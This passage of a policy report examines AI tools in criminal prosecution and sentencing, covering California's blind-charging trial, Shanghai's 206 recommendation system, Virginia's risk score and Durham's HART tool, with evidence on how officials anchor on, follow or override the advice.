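A much larger trial should provide better evidence. The registered plan, also titled *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), was to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation supporting the research, says the team was working with offices in California, Missouri and Washington. The trial would mainly test whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers also planned to measure its effect on overall charging rates and how much time it takes.

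Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended. The team had published no results by early December.

If the trial finds no effect, the result will be hard to interpret. Blinding might not work, or the offices might have had little bias to remove. The researchers calculated that they would have about an 81 percent chance of detecting an effect if the existing gap were 2.75 percentage points and blinding removed nearly all of it. The trial could easily miss a smaller bias. Prosecutors who handle both blinded and ordinary cases might also become more careful about race in the ordinary ones, which would make the tool look less effective than it is.

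Chohlas-Wood told Arnold Ventures that his "nightmare scenario" was a well-intentioned policy that made things worse.

### Lost context

Redaction could remove useful context along with race. The races of an attacker and a victim can help show that an assault was a hate crime. Names and personal details may also help a prosecutor see the suspect as a person, and without them she might become harsher toward everyone.

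The pilot gives some reason to worry about this. Prosecutors favoured charges in 68 percent of cases when they saw only the redacted report, but charged 57 percent after seeing the full file. Lost empathy is one possible explanation. Another is that prosecutors expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did. They may also have leaned toward charging when unsure, to avoid explaining a later change from dismissal to charges.

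Prosecutors see the missing context in the second stage, so the harm would depend on whether the first decision anchors the final one. Prosecutors in the pilot did not treat the first decision as binding, and changed 144 of 416 decisions.

| First decision, on the redacted report | Charged in the end | Dismissed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Two-thirds of the changes were from charging to dismissal. Prosecutors must explain a change in either direction, so in practice they more often had to explain a decision to let someone go. Unless the form makes explaining easy, a busy prosecutor has a small new reason to keep a weak case. The guidelines' list of standard explanations may help, since choosing "eligible for diversion" takes only a moment.

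### Assumptions about race and biased reports

Prosecutors may also assume a suspect's race when they can't see it. Walia and colleagues give the example of a place where most arrested people belong to one disadvantaged group. A prosecutor there who assumes every unnamed suspect belongs to that group might treat everyone equally harshly. Racial gaps in charging would then shrink, but only because white suspects were treated worse. The AUC test can't detect this assumption because it measures only whether someone can tell two cases apart.

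Bias in the police report is a bigger problem. If an officer calls a Black teenager "aggressive" and a white teenager "upset" for the same behaviour, bc2 leaves both words in place. The San Francisco public defender's office pointed out to Poggio that bc2 also cannot undo racial disparities in arrests, and Chohlas-Wood accepts this.

More lenient prosecutors don't necessarily fix racial disparities. The American Society of Criminology (2026) described a study of two prosecutors' offices that became less punitive under new leadership. The change benefited racial and ethnic groups equally, but the disparities in the cases that police sent to the offices remained. The researchers concluded that race-neutral reforms may not be enough.

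In *Justice without Sight?*, Tambornino argues that blind charging could even widen disparities. A prosecutor who doesn't know a defendant's race can't give less weight to a criminal record that biased policing may have lengthened. Some of the North Carolina prosecutors in Shaffer's study seemed to make that adjustment.

This objection is strong against hiding race throughout a case, but weaker against California's law. Prosecutors there learn the defendant's race before they make the final decision, and they can still reduce a felony to a misdemeanour without recording any change. The gap in the law that allows this leniency also hides unfairly harsh charges.

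A fair-looking process could also make the public too confident. Summer Stephan, the San Diego district attorney, told Poggio that early results showed prosecutors deciding on the facts and not on race, but that it was too soon for firm conclusions. Even complete statewide data would cover only the decision whether to charge. An office could have nearly identical first and final decisions for every racial group and still seek much harsher sentences for one of them.

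### A record of changed decisions

The law's most useful feature may be the record it creates. Jeff Reisig, the Yolo County district attorney, told Poggio that when people asked about bias, the most a prosecutor could say used to be "Trust me". Now a supervisor can compare what a prosecutor decided before and after learning someone's race, and read the reasons for any change. Without AI, offices could have kept such a record only by having staff redact every report by hand.

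Suppose an office's blind reviews recommend no charges for 100 Black suspects and 100 white suspects. After reading the full files, prosecutors charge 45 of the Black suspects and 30 of the white ones. The gap wouldn't prove discrimination, because prosecutors see new evidence when they learn the suspect's race. Perhaps more of the Black suspects' cases had incriminating video. But the office could check whether such explanations are true in those 75 cases, which would be much easier than searching thousands of ordinary files for signs of bias.

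Outside researchers could make the same comparison if they had the right data. Counties must collect their results every year and share anonymised figures with accredited research institutions. The state guidelines say these figures should include the suspect's race when a decision changed or a blind review failed, but they don't clearly require it for other cases. Without race data for those cases, researchers could count how many decisions changed for Black and white suspects, but they couldn't tell whether changes were more common for one group.

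## Case recommendations in Shanghai's prosecution service

Shanghai's 206 system proposes decisions to prosecutors, whereas California's software only hides information from them. The system finds similar past cases, suggests whether to detain a suspect and predicts the sentence. Prosecutors may show that prediction to suspects when they discuss a guilty plea. Shanghai has probably come closer than any other prosecution service to delegating such decisions, although a human prosecutor still makes the final choice.

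The main evidence on how case recommendations work in practice comes from law scholars Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin, who combined fieldwork with data from Shanghai's procuratorate (prosecution service). Their findings are easier to interpret with some knowledge of how Chinese prosecutions work without AI.

### Plea leniency without AI

Most criminal cases in China go through *plea leniency*, a procedure in which suspects get a reduced sentence for admitting guilt and accepting the recommended punishment. *Plea Leniency and Prosecution Centredness in China's Criminal Process* (He, 2023) reports that the procedure's share of criminal cases rose from 20.9 percent in January 2019 to 86.8 percent in 2020. The national prosecution service had set a target of 70 percent. The reduction is usually 10 to 30 percent. Unlike American prosecutors, Chinese prosecutors generally don't drop or reduce charges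 as part of the deal.

A suspect has almost nothing to gain by refusing to plead guilty. Chinese courts closed 1.1 million criminal cases in 2020 and acquitted in 1,040, of which 384 were minor cases brought by private individuals. That leaves about one acquittal in a case brought by prosecutors for every 1,700 cases closed. At those odds, the shadow-of-trial model implies that even an innocent person should plead guilty in return for a slightly lighter sentence.

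Appealing is risky too. In a case that the national prosecution service published as guidance for other prosecutors, a burglar accepted a sentence of 25 months and then appealed because he thought it too harsh. Prosecutors objected that he had broken his commitment, and he received 31 months.

The authorities provide a duty lawyer for suspects who don't hire their own, but these lawyers depend on good relations with prosecutors and rarely resist them. In one study, defence lawyers raised no objection to the prosecution's case in 99.67 percent of the cases surveyed. In another, duty lawyers never got more than ten minutes to negotiate. Some attend only to witness the suspect's signature. None of this depends on AI, so it is the baseline for judging what the 206 system has changed.

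### From the case file to a proposed sentence

The 206 system began as a check on evidence. Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (2017), written while Shanghai's courts were testing the system, described it as a tool for finding gaps and contradictions in a case. Shanghai's High People's Court developed it with iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company. More than 400 officials from the courts, procuratorate and police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to build into the software, according to *China*, a University of Oxford guide to AI in the country's criminal justice system. An early function checked that the case file contained every required piece of evidence.

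The fourth version does much more than the earlier ones. According to Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, a prosecutor enters the details of a case and the software searches a database of millions of cases for similar ones. A model trained on past verdicts then suggests an outcome using more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him.

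Some of these facts favour people with money. In China, forgiveness often follows compensation, so a thief who can pay his victim is more likely to get a lighter sentence. Human prosecutors consider forgiveness too, and there are good reasons to reward someone who repairs the harm. But a model trained on their decisions would also learn the advantage richer suspects have.

Police need a prosecutor's approval for a formal arrest, which can keep a suspect in custody until trial. The law allows such an arrest when bail would not prevent dangers such as a new crime, interference with witnesses or flight. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) reports that Shanghai's High People's Court developed a system that scores this danger using 32 indicators. A district in Guangzhou uses 43, and the city of Yuncheng uses 60. Officials generally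 enter the information, the system produces a score and a risk level, and the officials then decide. Wu and Lin say that 206 appears to have reduced arbitrary detention, but their summary gives no figure.

### Showing the forecast to a suspect

Wu and Lin give an example of how a prosecutor might use a forecast in plea leniency talks. She tells the suspect that the AI system predicts three to five years in prison, and that if he pleads guilty now, she can recommend a sentence at the lower end.

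This could help the suspect. According to He, many Chinese suspects used to distrust official promises of leniency, and there was a cynical saying that people who confessed would stay in prison forever. A forecast drawn from similar cases gives the suspect something more definite than a prosecutor's promise. If the prosecutor then proposed six years, the suspect would have reason to ask why.

The software's sentencing forecast may make an ordinary plea offer look generous. Since nearly nine in ten cases now go through plea leniency, most recent sentences already include the discount. Suppose that in 100 similar cases, 13 people refused to plead guilty and got five years each, while 87 pleaded guilty and got between three and four years. The software would report a range of three to five years. An offer of three and a half years would then look like a concession, although it is what people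 who plead guilty normally get. The developers could avoid this by giving separate forecasts for the two groups, but a suspect cannot find out whether they did.

The forecast is even less useful to an innocent person. Chinese verdicts include very few acquittals, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn which cases should fail. It can estimate how long similar defendants spend in prison, but not whether the evidence against him is weak enough to contest. The older evidence checks in the 206 system might catch that weakness, if the prosecutor acts on them before discussing the sentence.

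### Faster cases and more accepted sentences

Wu and Lin found that cases in which prosecutors used AI took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentence recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 percent of those made without it.

AI could plausibly save time, because software can search thousands of judgments much faster than a person. But prosecutors did not use AI in a random selection of cases. If they used it mostly in simple ones, those cases would have gone faster even without AI, and judges would have accepted more of the recommendations. The invented figures below show how large this effect could be, assuming that a routine case takes 10 days and judges accept 80 percent of the recommendations, while a difficult case takes 20 days and judges accept 50 percent.

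| Invented figures | Routine cases | Difficult cases | Average time | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 86% | 14% | 11.4 days | 75.8% |
| Without AI | 52% | 48% | 14.8 days | 65.6% |

The software has no effect in this example, yet the cases with AI take 23 percent less time and the acceptance rates match the real ones. The real results probably reflect both the software's effect and differences in case difficulty. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign similar cases at random to prosecutors with and without the system, or at least adjust for difficulty. Wu and Lin don't mention any such adjustment in their summary.

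Both acceptance rates are surprisingly low. He reports that Chinese courts confirmed 96.85 percent of prosecutors' proposed sentences in plea leniency cases in 2021. In *Bindingness or Determinacy*, a study of 32,916 drunk-driving judgments, Lin and Li found that acceptance was extremely high both before and after a 2018 law generally required courts to adopt these recommendations. Wu and Lin may have used a stricter definition of acceptance or a different mix of cases. Until the reason is clear, the ten-point gap is not a reliable forecast of what the software would do elsewhere.

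Even a real increase in judges' acceptance of prosecutors' recommendations would not show that the sentences were better. In one study, only 24 percent of judges considered the recommended sentences correct, but 95 percent followed them. Judges want to stay on good terms with prosecutors and avoid appeals, which gives them reason to follow recommendations they disagree with.

A judge's acceptance of a prosecutor's recommendation is even weaker evidence that the recommendation was sound when both use the same software. The 206 system gives sentencing recommendations to judges as well as prosecutors. Suppose it suggests 14 months for a theft that a careful judge would normally punish with 10. The prosecutor recommends 14 months, the judge sees the same figure in the system and accepts it, and the case is counted as a success. If the developers later add that verdict to the training data, the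 model will have another example of the same error to learn from.

The problem extends beyond Shanghai. In 2022, Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court said AI had a role in every verdict. In neighbouring Jiangsu, court software compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if they differ too much, according to the University of Oxford. If a prosecutor's software made similar predictions, the prosecutor would rarely propose a sentence that triggered the warning.

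### Anchoring

In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. This is good evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show how much the software lengthens or shortens a typical sentence.

Anchoring was already common in Chinese sentencing. Lin and Li found that judges were influenced more by prosecutors' recommendations of an exact sentence than by a range, and more by a range than by a general proposal. They suggest that the prosecutor's number acts as an anchor, and their explanation doesn't involve AI.

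The 206 system adds an earlier anchor. The number it displays can influence the prosecutor before she has formed her own view, then the suspect when she shows it to him, and finally the judge when she turns it into a formal recommendation. Officials expect to use the system in every criminal case in the city, so the same anchor could affect all of them.

Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. The same rule would make sense for prosecutors. If they had to record a proposed sentence before opening the recommendation, a supervisor could see how often the software changed their minds and in which direction, much as California's two-stage records show how often prosecutors change a charging decision. The rule would take back some of the time the system saves, and a hurried prosecutor could type in a number without thinking.

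### Avoiding responsibility

The complexity of 206 also makes it easier to pass on the blame for a wrong sentence. Wu and Lin call this accountability avoidance and warn that it threatens China's attempts to make officials answer for their decisions.

Those attempts may give officials an unusually strong reason to blame software for their decisions. Communist Party policy holds police, prosecutors and judges accountable for life for negligent or wrongful acts that lead to a wrongful conviction. Plea leniency already offers them some protection because, as He argues, the blame falls on the defendant who confessed "voluntarily". A recommendation from an official system gives them something else to blame.

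Courts try to prevent this with a rule that only the judge can bear judicial responsibility. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) described the rule in a report on Shenzhen, where courts have used AI in more than 600,000 cases. The rule establishes who is responsible, but an investigator would still need records to find out whether a mistake began with the evidence, the software or the person who accepted its output.

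Other systems can give prosecutors a personal reason to conform. Guo and Yang describe software in Jiangsu that drafts indictments and sentencing recommendations, and also tracks the number and quality of cases each prosecutor handles. Managers can use its ratings when deciding promotions. If the ratings reward speed or acceptance by judges, a prosecutor who takes time to argue for leniency could damage her career.

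### Defence lawyers without access

Shanghai's defence lawyers have no access to 206 and can't challenge its algorithms. Wu and Lin found that these lawyers often don't know when prosecutors are using it. Technology companies claim trade secrecy over its workings, so the defence can't check the sentence predictions that this publicly funded tool gives prosecutors.

Lawyers can use other products, such as Fa Xiaotao, which searches for similar cases and calculates how often each side won. But a lawyer using it couldn't see which cases 206, the prosecutor's system, had selected, or whether 206 had recorded that her client compensated the victim. Even if she found ten similar cases with lighter sentences, she might never learn why 206 had selected others.

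Letting defence lawyers see what prosecutors see in Shanghai's 206 system might not help much by itself. Research shows that lawyers' participation in plea leniency cases rose from less than 10 percent to nearly 50 percent without changing the overall outcomes. Seeing the same information won't make a lawyer more assertive if she is afraid of annoying the prosecutor. Most of the pressure on the suspect comes from the near certainty of conviction, the prosecutor's control over the evidence and the wait in detention, all of which would remain if Shanghai stopped using the system.

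In a country with more independent lawyers and a real chance of acquittal, access would help defendants much more. A lawyer could correct a wrong fact, compare the selected cases with others and advise her client to reject a bad offer. Secrecy there would take away a defence that might have worked. The Shanghai findings on anchoring probably apply more widely, since anchoring doesn't depend on weak lawyers.

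### The Pudong "AI prosecutor"

Another Shanghai system attracted international attention in 2021 because it chose the charge itself. The Pudong district procuratorate built and tested it with a team led by Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. SCMP's *Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor' that can press its own charges* quoted the team's claim that the system could "replace prosecutors in the decision-making process to a certain extent".

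The Korea Times' *'More than 97% accuracy': Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor'* reports that the researchers trained the program on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. The program converted a written description of a case into about 1,000 features, most of them too small or abstract to make sense to a person, and used them to select a charge. The 206 system would then assess the evidence.

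The prototype covered Shanghai's eight most common offences: theft, fraud, credit card fraud, deliberate injury, dangerous driving, running an illegal gambling business, obstruction of officials and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Its reported accuracy of more than 97 percent almost certainly measures agreement with the charges human prosecutors had filed, which is a poor test of whether those charges were right. The task was also easier than it sounds, because offences such as dangerous driving and running an illegal gambling business are easy to tell apart. Deciding whether to charge at all is harder, and the account in The Korea Times mentions no option to drop a case.

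Agreement with past charges is especially troubling for "picking quarrels", a vague offence that the authorities often use to suppress dissent. A model could reach 97 percent agreement by learning which kinds of protest had led to charges before. A prosecutor in Guangzhou also worried about who would be responsible for a mistake, and thought that software relying on past cases could not predict how the public would react to a new case.

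There is no public sign that Pudong's prosecutors ever put the prototype into regular use. By 2026 China's prosecution service was promoting a different kind of product, which assists prosecutors at every stage and is not presented as a replacement for them.

### What prosecutors use in 2026

Since 2025, prosecutors in 18 provincial-level regions have piloted software that helps with cases from arrival to trial. Legal Daily (2026), a state-run newspaper, reported in November that more than 700 offices use such systems for common offences such as dangerous driving, theft and fraud. The software reviews evidence, finds similar cases, helps set the sentence and drafts documents. A program that drafts an indictment also proposes a charge, because an indictment names an offence.

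These systems had assisted with more than 70,000 cases, or about 100 per office, which is still a small share of the roughly one million criminal cases that Chinese courts handle each year. The pilot offices, which were evaluating their own projects, said that drafting took about a third less time and that judges accepted more of their recommended sentences. Legal Daily gave no figures for the second claim.

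In Shanghai's Jiading district, software has also helped prosecutors find additional crimes. The Jiading procuratorate (2026) described a theft case in which a program sorted hundreds of thousands of items of phone data within minutes. The prosecutor, not the program, suspected a romance fraud after noticing transfers between the suspect and an online contact in amounts that Chinese couples use as declarations of love. Police confirmed that the suspect had hidden a marriage and, with an accomplice, had taken more than 550,000 yuan from the contact. The suspect received a 13-year sentence for theft and fraud combined.

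Hangzhou, southwest of Shanghai, has a sentencing tool that may be easier to check than 206. A prosecutor from the city's Xihu district told reporters that it combines a calculation under the official sentencing rules with a search for similar cases, and that it had been used in 16,000 cases, according to National Business Daily (2026). If prosecutors disclosed the calculation, a defence lawyer could repeat it and find the step she disagreed with. Prosecutors could also treat a large gap between the calculated sentence and the sentences in similar cases as a sign that past practice had drifted from the rules.

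The most extreme example of officials agreeing with software involves arrest decisions. Prosecutors in a district of Jinhua, also in Zhejiang province, use a system called Xiaozhi, which has 106 indicators drawn from more than 5,000 closed cases. It first looks for grounds that exclude arrest, then for grounds that require it, and scores only the cases in between. By July 2025 prosecutors had used it about 7,700 times and adopted 99.7 percent of its suggestions, according to a legal technology blog post republished by Huxiu (2026), which cites the procuratorate's own report. That means they departed from it about 23 times. The system might be very good, it might mostly repeat what these prosecutors would have done anyway, or they might have stopped checking its suggestions.

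## How officials use risk scores when they decide

Most defences of AI recommendations rely on a person being able to reject them. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, for example, leaves decisions about prosecution and sentencing to a judge or other official, whatever the software recommends. The protection this offers depends on how officials use the advice. They can accept it too readily, override it for some groups but not others, or ignore it.

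Judges across Virginia have had a risk score in many felony cases since 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but often departed from it. Its use brought no detectable improvement in public safety and did not reduce incarceration. The score is much simpler than a language model, and it informs sentences rather than charges, but the study shows how officials treat advice when real people's liberty is at stake.

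### Virginia's risk score

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, and the state's sentencing commission built a points system to find those least likely to reoffend. The system covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend prison or jail.

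In the system Stevenson and Doleac (2019) describe in an earlier version of their study, a probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for facts such as age, sex and earlier convictions. Until a revision in 2013, being unemployed or unmarried could also affect the total. If the total falls below a cutoff, they tick a box on the cover sheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Alternative punishment usually means probation or a short jail term instead of prison.

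Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier terms in prison or jail add only nine. Young people do reoffend more often, but the score counts their youth against them, while courts have traditionally treated their immaturity as a reason to punish them less.

The risk score is also a weak predictor of future crime. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.579, where random guessing would get 0.5. A more complex model with more information reached only 0.591, so the score's simple arithmetic was not the main problem. Future crime is hard to predict, especially among people who have all committed similar low-level offences.

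### How often judges followed it

In the early years, judges followed 44 percent of the recommendations for an alternative sentence. They also gave alternatives to 16 percent of the people without a recommendation.

*Assessing Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2019) reports a similar pattern in records from 2016. Of the people scored as low risk, 42 percent got an alternative sentence, compared with 23 percent of those scored as higher risk. The higher-risk group was larger, so about four in ten alternative sentences went to people the tool had not recommended for one.

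Judges varied widely around these averages. One judge gave alternatives to 7 percent of low-risk defendants and another to 85 percent. Although the state had given every judge the same score, a defendant's chance of benefiting from it depended heavily on who heard the case.

### Accepting the advice too readily

A high rate of agreement, such as the 99.7 percent in Jinhua, doesn't prove that officials have stopped using their own judgment. It is better to test whether advice changes their decisions when it adds almost no information, as Virginia's cutoff allows.

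Someone who scores one point below the cutoff poses nearly the same risk as someone one point above it, but only the lower scorer gets the tick. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below the cutoff. They found no sign that the two groups differed in age, race, offence or recent convictions, or that staff had manipulated scores to move people across it. Yet people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

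The sentencing commission chose the cutoff to select the lowest-risk quarter of defendants, not to mark a sharp rise in risk. A defendant who scored one point above it could lose a chance at leniency. Two people with almost identical records could therefore get different sentences partly because of the commission's target, even though the judge signed both.

This is good evidence that judges rely on a label, but weaker evidence that they are careless. Any diversion policy needs a cutoff, and a judge might follow the state's cutoff for the same reason she follows other guidelines. The effect was also modest, since most people near the cutoff would have received the same kind of sentence on either side of it.

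### Overriding it for some people

Judges departed from the score more often for some groups than for others. The table compares defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The percentages are approximate conversions of the appendix estimates.

| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar people |
|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
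| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

When Stevenson and Doleac added their own, more detailed risk estimate to the comparison, the differences barely changed, which suggests that they don't come from judges knowing more about risk than the score could capture. Judges seem to have had other aims, such as sparing young people or keeping mothers with their children. Predicted reoffending doesn't explain the gap between Black and white defendants, though some of the gap could reflect details of the crimes that are missing from the data.

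Being able to override the risk score let judges keep showing leniency to young defendants, but it also let them sentence Black defendants more harshly. Telling judges to override the score less often would have reduced both. To keep the leniency without the harsher sentences, a court would have to check which defendants benefit when judges depart from the score.

Virginia's rules make such a check harder. Judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, and a tick in the box adds the alternative sentence to the range that complies with them. A judge may therefore have to justify sparing someone who has no tick, but can jail someone despite a tick, which is the more worrying kind of override, and stay within the guidelines without giving any reasons.

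Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions that also found racial differences in overrides. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the analysis, reports that judges treated Black and white defendants about equally on the basis of their scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative, judges refused it more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms were about a month longer on average than those of similar white defendants. Both analyses use Virginia records, so they don't show whether the pattern exists elsewhere.

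Two experiments provide some evidence from outside Virginia. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, researchers randomly assigned 340 judges to versions of one fictional case. Adding risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. In *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, 246 people who work in pretrial courts read about a Black or white person with a low or high risk score. A high score made them more likely to attach conditions to release when the person was white, but not when he was Black.

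An audit of the software alone would miss these effects, because the inequality came from how people used the risk information, which was the same for both groups.

### Effects on sentences and reoffending

Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing eligible defendants before and after it was introduced. They used defendants whose offences made them ineligible as a control group, to account for other changes in sentencing over the same years. The chance of incarceration and the average sentence for nonviolent offenders hardly changed, although the tool was meant to keep more of them out of prison.

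Judges became more lenient toward people whose box was ticked and harsher toward people whose box was blank, and the two effects cancelled out. Apparently they treated a blank box as a signal too. A charging tool designed only to flag candidates for diversion could similarly lead to harsher treatment of people it doesn't flag, if prosecutors read the absence of a flag as a reason to charge.

Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that this shift toward incarcerating people with higher scores reduced crime, although it should have. This was probably partly because judges were lenient toward the young, and so often spared the people with the highest predicted risk.

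Ho is more positive about the tool. He found that a recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. The total number of people behind bars could still have stayed the same, because others may have received harsher sentences.

The two analyses are harder to reconcile on reoffending. Ho reports that about 14 percent of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative sentence, compared with 25.7 percent when the judge incarcerated them instead. He concludes that following the tool reduces crime. But judges chose whom to incarcerate, and they may have picked people who were already more likely to reoffend, for reasons the data don't record.

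The comparison around the cutoff largely avoids that problem, and its result is the opposite. People just above the cutoff were incarcerated more often and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, partly because some of them spent much of that time locked up. This doesn't show that incarceration was worthwhile, but it is a good reason to doubt that overriding the tool caused the extra crime in Ho's figures.

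In one of Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, judges follow every recommendation to keep a defendant out of prison and jail, and the incarceration rate for eligible defendants falls by 19 percentage points. But full compliance would also have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was about 4 points, because judges kept making exceptions.

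Across the state, the score had no detectable effect on racial disparities, although the 2019 analysis could not rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac treat the result as a warning rather than a general rule, because these judges may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

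### Ignoring it

Some judges didn't want the score. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan quote one who said he paid very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges' interest also faded over time. They gave alternatives to 45 to 50 percent of low-risk defendants in the earlier years but 35 to 40 percent later, and the jump in sentences at the cutoff shrank soon after the tool was introduced.

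Other judges had nowhere to send people. In a survey of 85 Virginia judges, 70 percent called local treatment programmes less than adequate and another 5 percent called them virtually non-existent. Garrett and Monahan found that judges' use of alternatives without jail ranged from 44 percent in areas with the fewest treatment resources to 71 percent in those with the most. A prosecutor whose county has no diversion programme would have the same problem, however good the software's advice.

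When officials ignore a tool, they show about as much mercy and treat people about as equally as they did before, with whatever bias they already had. Responsibility is clearer because nobody can blame the score. But the public may believe that a scientific instrument is guiding decisions when it has little influence, and an office could test the tool's accuracy every year without noticing this.

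### A score as political cover

Officials can also use a score to defend a decision they already wanted to make. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. Yet sentences for rape were about 24 percent shorter on average afterward.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Several judges told them that releasing someone who commits another crime threatens a judge's career more than jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. If the person had a low score, the judge could point to it as a second opinion. This explanation is plausible but unproved, since the tool might also have changed what judges believed about risk. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of four large American criminal courts, similarly finds that judges' concerns about their own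 legitimacy affect how they use risk scores in pretrial release decisions.

An elected district attorney has much the same incentive to be harsh, so a recommendation for diversion could make leniency politically safer by letting the district attorney place some of the blame for a bad outcome on the recommendation. But a prosecutor who followed a recommendation to charge could shift blame in the same way.

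### The score in plea talks

Although most research on Virginia's risk score focuses on judges, prosecutors influence many of the sentences. About 12 percent of the state's felony convictions in the period came from trials and the rest from guilty pleas. Many plea agreements named a specific sentence, which the judge could accept or reject. Some of the overrides in the sentencing records may therefore have begun as a prosecutor's offer.

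*Risk assessment in sentencing and plea bargaining* (Monahan, Metz and colleagues, 2019) surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers in 14 of Virginia's judicial circuits. Most prosecutors and most defence lawyers said they explicitly mentioned statistical risk estimates in plea negotiations at least "sometimes". Defence lawyers were much more likely than prosecutors to object to using the estimates.

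They may object because the score for nonviolent offenders can hurt a defendant in practice, though officially it can only help. If judges count a blank box against a defendant, a prosecutor can do the same and refuse to offer probation. Follow-up interviews with 30 lawyers suggest another reason. Prosecutors saw the public as their client and tended to believe that past behaviour predicts future behaviour, while defence lawyers focused on the individual defendant. Neither group generally considered the score more valid than its own professional experience.

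The survey shows that a score designed for judges can come up in private plea negotiations, where nobody has to record how much it mattered. The survey doesn't show whether mentioning the score changed an offer. According to Stevenson and Doleac's contacts at the sentencing commission, staff were also less likely to complete the score when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. When they didn't, the lawyers had agreed on the sentence without a score, and the judge had none to compare it with.

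### Durham's HART tool

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used a risk tool earlier in the process, when police were deciding what to do with people they had arrested. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) classified people in custody as being at high, medium or low risk of reoffending. It was a *random forest*, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. A medium forecast could make someone eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered support in place of prosecution.

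HART relied mostly on criminal history, along with facts such as age, sex and postcode. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) discusses the danger of using postcodes. If police respond to forecasts by focusing on certain areas, they will arrest more people there, and a later version of the model will associate those areas with even higher risk.

During a two-year pilot, custody sergeants and HART each classified the same kind of cases, and HART was slightly better overall at predicting reoffending (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). This comparison doesn't show whether a sergeant who saw HART's forecast would follow it. Because HART's advantage was so small, a sergeant who always deferred to it would gain little accuracy and might overlook a good reason for diversion.

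Durham has since stopped using HART, but the tool's place in the process is still relevant because a mistaken high-risk forecast could rule out diversion before a prosecutor read the file. The prosecutor could still refuse a recommendation to charge, but might not know that a forecast had already ruled out the most lenient option.

### From a single number to a fluent memo

Some of these findings probably apply to prosecutors who read AI memos. Officials bring their own priorities and biases to any advice, and they can't follow a recommendation for treatment that doesn't exist. They may also read meaning into what a tool's output omits.

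The rate at which judges rejected the score is much less likely to carry over to prosecutors using AI. Virginia's score saved judges almost no work, so they could ignore it without adding to their workload. When an AI system drafts a charging memo, it does part of the prosecutor's work, and if she rejects the memo she may have to write another. Her supervisor may also question the delay. Both are reasons to expect prosecutors to accept the memos more often than Virginia judges followed the score.

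Mercy may also be harder to preserve. A judge given a risk score could still see that a defendant was 19 and guess that his age had raised the score. A prosecutor who reads only a memo can't make an exception for a fact it omits. On the other hand, a memo gives reasons, and a careful prosecutor could check them against the file and catch a mistake that a number or a ticked box would hide. The main uncertainty is whether busy prosecutors would do this.

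An experiment with working prosecutors could settle many of the open questions about how they use AI advice. Researchers would take closed case files, remove the outcomes and have an independent panel identify the cases that prosecutors should decline or divert. They would then randomly assign prosecutors to decide each case with no AI, with an AI memo from the start, or with a memo that appears only after they have recorded a first decision. Some memos would contain a planted error, such as omitting a witness statement or recommending a charge despite an illegal search. Researchers would also vary the suspect's age and race across the files to test whether prosecutors override the AI more often for some groups than for others.

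The most important result would be how often prosecutors rejected bad advice compared with good advice. If 30 percent of prosecutors without AI declined a flawed case and only 20 percent did so after reading a bad memo, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the effect depended on the suspect's race would require many more decisions.

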